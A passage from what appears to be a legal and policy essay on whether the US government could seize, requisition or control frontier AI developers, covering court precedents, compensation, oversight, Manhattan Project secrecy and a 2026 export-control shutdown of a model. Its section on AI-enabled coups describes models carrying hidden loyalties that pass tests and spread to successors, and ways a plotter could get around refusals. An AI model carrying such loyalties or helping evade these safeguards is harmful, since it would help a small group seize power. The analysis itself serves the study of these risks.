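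The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the court held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes and had decided against it. The DPA still contained its requisition power in 1952, but the government told the court that the procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

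Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
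3. If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and courts will uphold it only if the Constitution gives him the power and leaves Congress no say.

Justice Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, for presidential actions that go against the will of Congress, because Congress had passed several laws on seizing property and Truman had followed none of them. Seizing OpenAI without a statute would probably fall in the same category. The Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire and has renewed other parts of the Act for seven decades. A court could easily conclude from that history that Congress had refused to give presidents the power.

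Government lawyers would argue for the second category. They would say that Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI company, and that its silence does not prohibit a seizure. They could point to *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders on claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted presidents' settlements of claims against foreign governments. But Congress has no comparable history of accepting seizures of software companies. A catastrophe would help the government's case more than this precedent. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, thought that a president might act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure.

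The government's best route is to move the seizure into the first category. The Military Selective Service Act, still in force, lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and run it, with fair compensation. Government lawyers could argue that a developer triggered this power by refusing a military order. The developer would reply that the law covers "articles or materials" and was written for factories, and that the armed forces are not a chatbot's exclusive users. Even if the government won, it would possess the facility only to fill the order, and the shareholders would still own the company.

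*Youngstown* protects an AI company less well than it protected a steelmaker. Truman held the mills for 55 days, and the owners then got back everything he had taken. Officials who seized a developer's servers could copy the model weights on the first day and keep the copies after returning the servers. A court could order the government to delete them, but the company would have trouble verifying that the government had done so.

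### How earlier takeovers ended

The United States has taken control of large private businesses many times, usually during a war or financial crisis. The table shows some of the main cases.

| Takeover | Legal basis | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, December 1917 | A 1916 army funding law, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | Congress returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920 |
| Telephone and telegraph networks, August 1918 | A resolution of Congress | The government returned them a year later |
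| North American Aviation's California plant, June 1941 | Powers that President Roosevelt claimed as president | The Army left after about three weeks, once the strike was over |
| Montgomery Ward, a retailer, 1944 | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 | The government left in October 1945, after the war |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | No statute | The Supreme Court ended the seizure in June 1952 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies, September 2008 | A housing law that Congress had passed that July | Still under government control in 2025 |
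| AIG, an insurer, September 2008 | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 |
| General Motors, 2009 | The 2008 financial rescue law | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013 |

In the wartime cases, the government took possession of businesses but not ownership. The clearest example is the railroads, which President Wilson took over because traffic was jammed on the way to the Atlantic ports. Most of their managers stayed. The 1918 law promised the owners their average operating income from the three years before the takeover and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. After the war, the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress chose to return the railroads. The guaranteed payments had cost the Treasury more than the railroads earned.

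A fixed end date, set before anyone knew how well public control would work, was probably the most useful safeguard in these laws. The laws for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set no end date, and an arrangement that officials called temporary lasted more than 17 years. Congress also made the government the sole owner of nuclear material in 1946 and did not allow private ownership until 1964.

The AIG rescue also shows the limits of a purchase that is voluntary in name only. The Federal Reserve lent the company $85 billion, and the government received almost 80 percent of its shares in return. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. In 2015 a trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded no money, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the finding two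 years later because the claim belonged to AIG, not Starr. OpenAI and Anthropic had no trouble finding investors in 2026, so a judge could not deny them compensation for the same reason.

### What just compensation would cost

A court normally sets compensation at fair market value on the day of the taking, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The owner does not get more if the government needs the property badly. If officials seized a model because it could disable an enemy's air defences, compensation would still depend on what private buyers would pay for it. Courts also try to disregard changes in value that the taking itself causes, so a government should not be able to drive down a company's shares by threatening a takeover and then pay the lower price. In practice, it would be hard to separate the effect of the threat from other causes of changes in AI share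 prices.

The government would have to pay for a developer's intangible assets as well as its buildings and chips. The Army took over a laundry for most of the Second World War, and the owner lost its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for that loss as well as rent for the plant. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A frontier developer would cite *Kimball* to claim the value of its customer base and *Monsanto* to claim the value of its weights and methods.

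OpenAI is reportedly valued at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a court could start from their market price. At OpenAI's reported valuation and an illustrative round figure of $1 trillion for Anthropic, the two companies together would cost $2.4 trillion.

Buying both companies would cost more than the entire defence budget requested for fiscal 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) puts the administration's request, which Congress had not yet agreed to, at $1.45 trillion, made up of $1.1 trillion in ordinary annual spending and $350 billion through a separate budget bill. OpenAI alone would cost 97 percent of that, and the two companies together would cost as much as about 20 months of defence spending at the requested rate. The R Street Institute notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the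 large AI companies. At the same prices, half of these two would cost $1.2 trillion, unless the government obtained the shares under a law that courts did not regard as a taking.

These are gross costs, since the government would receive two companies and their revenue in return and could sell them later, as it did with AIG. But if important staff and customers left, the government would have paid the price of a leading developer for something worth much less. A private valuation also includes decades of expected profit from selling to businesses and consumers, which a security project does not need. An amount equal to OpenAI's valuation would fund almost six years of the largest project that Berg and Ho considered, at $244 billion a year.

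The cost also bears on who may order a takeover. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure, because a seizure obliges the government to pay and only Congress can appropriate money. Congress has since set up a permanent fund that pays court judgments against the government without a new vote. A president could therefore take a company first and leave the bill to a later Congress, if the courts accepted the seizure as lawful.

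### Taking the computing power instead

The government could gain much of the same control without acquiring the companies' shares, by monopolizing computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that compulsory contracts under the Defense Production Act might let the government do this legally, but says people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

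The government would begin by placing rated orders with Nvidia for its newest chips and with the cloud companies for their largest data centres. These orders would require the suppliers to serve the project before OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers would keep their staff, weights and existing products, but they could not train successors to their best models. Most developers would probably then agree to work for the project as contractors, since it would be the only place to do frontier research.

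Cases from the First World War suggest that the developers might get no compensation for their losses. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year. A customer, Omnia, had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, and sued for its lost profit. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract. A developer that had reserved chips or cloud capacity would be in much the same position if the government requisitioned them.

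The developer would rely on *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931) instead. The government had requisitioned the electricity from a power company at Niagara Falls, which stopped a paper mill from using water it had a right to draw. The court ordered compensation because the government had in effect taken the mill's right to the water. A developer with a long lease on a particular data centre could make a similar claim, and one that owned its data centre would have a stronger claim. Even then, the government would have to pay only for the use of the buildings and chips, not for the business that depended on them.

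Taking over computing capacity would still be expensive. If Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta kept spending at the rate they planned for 2026, a government that took all their new capacity would pay as much as OpenAI's valuation within two years. The government would not need all of that capacity, because a frontier training run requires a very large number of advanced chips in one place or on a fast network, and most ordinary cloud computing runs on smaller systems. The project could also rent its spare capacity to companies that agreed not to train frontier models, much as Belfield proposes for older chips.

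The condition on controlling the civilian market is the legal weak point. A few large orders for a real military programme fit the DPA's ordinary use. Orders for more chips than the programme can use, placed to keep them from everyone else, look like control of general distribution, which would require the president to make the findings about scarcity and hardship. Judges usually defer to such findings on national security, but in recent years the Supreme Court has also demanded clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. Closing down private frontier AI would surely be such a decision. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit this kind of control to one year, plus at most 180 days if the president reported to Congress that defence needs required it. Even 18 months without a new training run could leave a developer too far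 behind to compete.

### Can the government order a different model?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. It never tested the threat in court. Its chances of winning would have depended on what it ordered, because an order to remove a contract clause demands much less than an order to retrain a model.

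If the Pentagon ordered the existing Claude model without Anthropic's usual restrictions, the government could argue that the order changes only the terms, since the product exists and Anthropic can deliver it. Anthropic's best defence is the Commerce Department rule that a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". If a ban on mass surveillance is one of those terms, Anthropic may refuse to supply a buyer who does not accept it.

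The government can argue that the rule is about price, delivery and credit, and was never meant to let a supplier decide how an army uses its equipment. It can also point out that Anthropic negotiates different terms with different customers, which makes it harder to call any one set of terms regular. The Commerce Department wrote the rule, so it could also try to rewrite it. The government has a reasonable but far from certain case on this first demand.

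The Pentagon's case is weaker if the model refuses the work. jhallard imagines a Claude whose refusals are built into its weights, so dropping the contract terms would not remove them. The Pentagon would then have to order a retrained model. Anthropic could answer that it has no such product, and the Commerce rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. It could add that nobody can specify the result of retraining in advance, because researchers do not fully understand how training a model to refuse some tasks affects its ability at others. A court would have difficulty deciding whether the company had delivered what the contract required.

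The government could answer that defence by saying that it was ordering a service Anthropic already performs. Developers routinely adapt their models for customers, and in 2025 Anthropic announced versions for national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. During the pandemic in 2020, President Trump used the DPA to order ventilators from General Motors, which had never sold them, but this is a limited precedent because the company was already preparing to make them and did not contest the order.

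Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that choosing which values to train into a model is expression, and that the government may not compel a company to express values it rejects. The government would answer that it is buying a tool for official use, and that nobody will mistake the tool's output for Anthropic's opinions. Courts have protected computer code and social media companies' selection of posts as speech, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on AI training.

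If the government wins on every point, the order binds the company, and a judge can fine the company for not complying. But the engineers who know how to do the retraining can still resign, because the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts.

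## Which checks weaken inside a government project

A developer under compulsory orders can still sue, and its engineers can still leave for a competitor. In a single government project, the state holds the models, employs or directs the researchers, and decides what outsiders may learn. This changes all eight checks on the state's power and weakens most of them.

### Competition and the power to refuse

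Competition disappears by design, since the project replaces the private developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have the technical skill to spot misconduct at another developer and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good products to stay in business, which gives ordinary customers access to strong AI. A single project could keep its best model for itself without losing customers. Judges, journalists and members of Congress might then have to oversee the project with weaker AI than its own staff used.

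A government project would also remove a company's power to refuse. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were terms that a supplier set for a customer. Inside a government project, the same bans would be internal rules, which a senior official could change without anyone else's consent. A researcher who objected would be a subordinate disobeying an instruction. US law protects civil servants who refuse an order that would make them break the law, but not those who refuse to connect a poorly tested model to a military network if doing so is legal, however reckless.

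### What secrecy does to staff, testers and courts

Staff could still resign, but a resignation is a poor warning if the person leaving cannot explain it. Employees who publish classified information risk prison, rather than the lawsuit they would risk by breaking a company's confidentiality agreement. Officials can also end a researcher's career in secret work by withdrawing a security clearance, and courts have rarely examined the reasons for such withdrawals since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

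Hastings-Woodhouse found gaps in the lawful alternatives. Several agencies run "dissent channels" through which staff can challenge a policy, but the federal office that handles whistleblower cases calls legal protection for people who use them "untested". The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. She would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, and would let a representative argue for a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous.

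Independent testers would need clearances from the government whose model they were testing, and could not publish what they found unless officials agreed.

Courts can act only if someone knows enough to sue and can produce evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case in which the Air Force refused to show even the judge its report on a fatal bomber crash. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. The privilege can hurt contractors as well as critics. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies argued that the Navy had withheld knowledge of stealth technology that they needed to build an aircraft. The Court granted neither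 side relief because a trial would have exposed secrets. A developer in a dispute with the project's managers could also be left without a legal remedy.

Elections suffer from secrecy as well. In November 1944 Americans re-elected President Roosevelt without knowing that he was building an atomic bomb.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb either, although they voted to pay for it. At first officials took the money from general funds, such as those of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead, and they wanted much more money. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his colleagues asked congressional leaders to provide $800 million, hide it and discourage questions. Congress approved the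 money in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production".

Only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew what the Manhattan Project money was for. One senator learned of the secret briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson searched the floor debates and found nobody who questioned the item. The press was no more effective as a check. When Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, saw one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter, he took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about the project, and the reporter never did.

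More members of Congress knew that some large secret project existed, because it employed so many people and their constituents talked. In February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members were growing impatient with the cost and with being told nothing officially. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington state. Stimson had persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman learned what the project was only when he became president.

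Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions. The subcommittee did not object, but Representative Albert Engel, who helped set the Army's budget, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel's influence over the budget eventually got him a visit to the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, but it did not equip him to judge whether the weapon was wise or how anyone planned to use it.

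A government could not hide the existence of an AGI project so easily, because the project would absorb some of the world's best-known companies, but it could hide what the models can do and who uses them. Congress now has permanent committees that oversee secret programmes, but the defence secretary may restrict information about the most sensitive ones to the chair and senior minority member of four congressional panels, which is again eight people.

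### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress created formal oversight of atomic energy only after the war. The Truman administration first backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Groves said the commission needed those powers to prevent misuse, while many of the project's scientists complained about the bill. Congress instead passed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon.

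The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put a five-member civilian commission in charge of both weapons and peaceful uses. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, this was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate. It had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee became fully operative only in 1947, more than a year after Hiroshima. The duty to inform survives in the US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter, which now applies it to the energy secretary, and would arguably cover an AGI project run by the Energy Department.

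The Act improved greatly on wartime practice by giving eighteen members of Congress a legal right to information. During the war, a handful had depended on what officials chose to tell them. But the committee did not share its secrets widely, so the rest of Congress had to trust it. Over time the committee promoted nuclear power as keenly as it oversaw it, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

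Civilian control did not end the abuse of secrecy either. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes to the bill added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. In April 1947, an official of the new commission told staff to classify documents on human radiation experiments if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. This used secrecy to protect the commission from the press and the courts, not to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union.

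### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Secret programmes have always depended on many people who might leak, refuse or resign. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he counts officers who refuse illegal orders among the restraints on American governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. Until now, seizing power illegally has required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians. If AI can do their jobs, a very small group might seize power without them, even in an established democracy. The paper identifies three risk factors.

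The simplest way checks could weaken is through AI that is loyal to office-holders. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems trained to obey their instructions, and each replacement might look like an ordinary cost saving. But staff can resist abuses of power in ways that an AI system trained only to obey would not. Soldiers may refuse to fire on protesters, and a clerk told to falsify a document may call a reporter.

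Secret loyalties are harder to notice. Someone with enough access to the training process could build a model that passes its tests and behaves normally until it has a chance to serve that person. The model might help train its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, and armed forces could eventually be using models loyal to someone they had never dealt with.

Exclusive access to powerful capabilities would give a few people an advantage even if nobody tampered with the models. They might control the only AI that far exceeds humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, hacking or persuasion. With a large data centre, they could have AI do the work of millions of experts on a private plan, and no outsider would have comparable advice on how to stop them.

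Centralization affects some of these risks more than others. A government could fill its army with obedient AI even if it bought from five competing suppliers, although having several would make it harder for one person to control everything. Centralization matters more for secret loyalties and exclusive access. Forethought, which also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that a single project would leave fewer outside experts able to detect a hidden loyalty and no Western rival with similar models. Private development would not remove the risk of secret loyalties, since a chief executive could plant one too.

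All this concerns AI that does not yet exist, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to study. But coup plotters have often won with a few battalions, because the rest of the army waited to see who would come out on top. The danger could therefore arrive well before machines do most of a military's work, even if they soon replace few of the more than one million active-duty troops in the United States. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conclude that governments should avoid centralizing AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

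### One Western project or several

Forethought's earlier paper weighs those other risks and reaches a far less certain conclusion. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but the gain might be modest because regulation could also slow the race, teams inside a project may still compete, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than each other.

A government project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling computing power might lengthen it, but bureaucracy might cancel the gain, and China might centralize in response, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had founded a project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause when models became dangerous.

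Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the government's best protection. But it is also a more tempting target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought suspects that centralization would protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to do so.

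A government project would clearly increase the concentration of power, though good design might limit the increase. Companies would work closely with the government in any case, but there is only one president, so the White House can be more closely involved in each project when there are fewer of them. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good. It published the paper as a rough research note and warns against being very confident in centralization.

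The guess depends partly on how likely other disasters are. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. A reader who thinks that chance is much higher could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer a single project, provided the project would actually slow down.

Forethought disputes the claim that a single project is inevitable, which some people give as a reason to plan for one. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought also thinks that how well development is run matters more than whether there is one project or several.

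### What a public charter can add

Supporters of a public project can reply that private developers already face weak checks. Voters do not choose who runs OpenAI. The Bill of Rights mostly does not bind companies, so a developer that reads its customers' conversations does not have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, while a government project would. Federal agencies must preserve their records, and anyone can request copies under the Freedom of Information Act, but the public has no comparable right to see a developer's emails.

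Congress could also write a charter that limits what the project may do, vote on its money each year and require the Senate to confirm its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse describes existing institutions that Congress could adapt, such as inspectors general, who can demand an agency's records, issue subpoenas and investigate complaints from whistleblowers. The defence secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year, and all but the secret material becomes public within 60 days. Congress has created special inspectors general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue, and could create one with expertise in AI.

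She uses the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a model for her expert board. Its five members must be experts in nuclear safety, and at most three may belong to the same political party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them, so her board would need stronger powers.

These protections have gaps where an AGI project would need them most. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and often does not cover documents that a contractor creates and keeps. A joint venture like Aschenbrenner's might therefore combine state secrecy with corporate privacy. Presidents can also remove overseers. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body that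 Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model.

A charter also has to come early. Roosevelt's Manhattan Project ran for years without one, and a president who began an AGI project with existing contracts and priority orders could do the same. Congress would then have to impose rules on an organization that already held the most powerful models.

### Safeguards for a single project

Most proposed safeguards try to rebuild the checks that centralization removes, but inside the project. For example, splitting authority over the model weights would restore a limited power to refuse. The project could encrypt the weights and split the key among its director, an independent board and an officer who answers to Congress. Nobody could then unlock a stored model alone, which would stop a thief with one official's credentials or a director who wanted a private copy.

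The arrangement would fail if one person could appoint or pressure all the keyholders. It also protects a stored model better than a running one, because someone who can already give a model instructions may not need a copy. A director with enough chips and loyal staff could also train a second model and give nobody else a key. Sharing the parts among countries, as Forethought suggests for an international project, would make collusion harder. But Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of that research as unfinished work that the group does not plan to continue.

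Several independent overseers could stop a manager from hiding a bad test result or starting a reckless training run. In addition to the board, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an audit team and a separate team that only estimates risk, because having to decide whether to go ahead may bias people's estimates. The overseers would lose their independence if they all relied on the project's managers for information, or if one official could dismiss them all.

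Her board would judge only whether a model is technically safe and leave strategic uses to others, so it could approve a model that reliably spied on citizens. She puts concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals.

Models that refuse unlawful orders would address that problem more directly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup or build secret loyalties into other models. If the refusals held, a leader who replaced reluctant officials with AI would still face refusals. The easiest way around them is to retrain the model or use a version without refusals, so the safeguard depends on who controls training. A plotter could also divide the plan into harmless-looking tasks, or show the model a legal opinion that approves the order. Honest commanders would object to the safeguard too, because a model that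 wrongly refuses an order in battle could get people killed. They would want a way to override refusals, which a plotter could also use.

Audits for secret loyalties would need access to the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to run these audits, which could catch someone who hid a loyalty carelessly and deter others from trying. But no known method reliably finds a well-hidden loyalty, and if auditors used the project's own AI to search for one, that AI might itself be compromised.

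Forethought also suggests limiting the project to safety tests and pre-training, the first large stage of building a model. The project would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, for them to adapt and sell. This would keep experts working outside the project and prevent it from monopolizing the use of advanced AI. The government could undermine this arrangement by withholding the newest models on security grounds. A private developer that stopped selling would lose its income, but a project that withheld models would only be breaking a rule. Forethought has seen no plan that convincingly explains what would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it had enough power.

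## Government control over testing and release

A government can gain some control over what a private AI developer releases without taking ownership of the company. In the United States, this began in 2023 with a reporting requirement. By June 2026, officials had used a single letter to cut off all customers' access to a finished model.

### Reporting and voluntary tests

The duty to report came from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act's power to demand information and covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later used in SB 53. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department which training runs they were carrying out or planning, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in safety tests.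 Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

Under the order, a developer could still release a model after reporting an alarming test result. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. His administration then consistently resisted proposals that might slow AI innovation, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Brisbois.

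Voluntary testing continued after the order ended. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, examines frontier models under agreements with their developers. It signed the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

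CAISI can test a model and tell the developer what it found, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a launch. Its independence is limited because it is part of a cabinet department.

### The order of June 2026

The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos in April 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, and could combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial companies so they could repair their own systems, then to about 40 more after consulting US security agencies. When Anthropic wanted to add 111 organizations, many of them abroad, it sent the government a list, which the administration approved. Officials were thus helping to decide who could use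 a private company's product before any order covered such decisions.

President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, turned this practice into a procedure. It applies to any "covered frontier model", a category based on a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, regardless of computing power or the developer's size. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring that ability and to set the threshold for coverage. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

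The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may happen well before the model goes on general sale.

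Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports, citing a consultant, that the president put off signing that draft in late May after objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

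The order's section on frontier models does not authorise officials to require a licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order. The developer might not know how close its model was to the threshold, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

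Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's AI cybersecurity order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

The disclaimer also applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves all powers that agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, and did so ten days later.

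### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

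Anthropic's relations with security officials were already poor. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond the approved list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

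The immediate warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes media reports that concern about unauthorized Chinese access also influenced the decision.

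Accounts of 12 June differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

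A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either version in any country, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States because officials treat giving them controlled technology as exporting it (a "deemed export").

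Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans, whose use the letter did not restrict. The government's export restriction had in effect become a recall of a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It said that the letter gave no specific concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, so the government could check the results.

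Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own testers rated Fable's safeguards more highly than the letter implied.

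### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one exporter that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a rule on foreign military intelligence, lets the department require a licence for specific exports.

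Lawyers disagreed about whether this was enough. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's decision earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that these powers were not designed for publicly available AI that customers use over the internet. The order might also violate the First Amendment, which protects some computer code.

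The Harvard Law Review notes that the law has not settled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends its model a prompt and receives a reply. The model weights stay on the company's servers, and only the reply crosses the border. The government could argue that a foreign spy who can use a powerful model remotely has little need for the weights. That argument is persuasive if the model does something dangerous that the spy could not get elsewhere, but Anthropic denied that its model did.

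The provision on emerging technologies raises a further difficulty, because the 2018 act sets up a process for identifying them that involves several departments and allows public comment. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

The department withdrew the letter before any court had ruled on these questions. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that Anthropic had no opportunity to litigate, and no administrative process to go through, before the shutdown. A lawsuit would also have been difficult. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and the claim that officials exceeded their powers. Export rules allow an internal appeal, but it goes to Kessler, the under secretary for industry and security.

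### How the suspension ended

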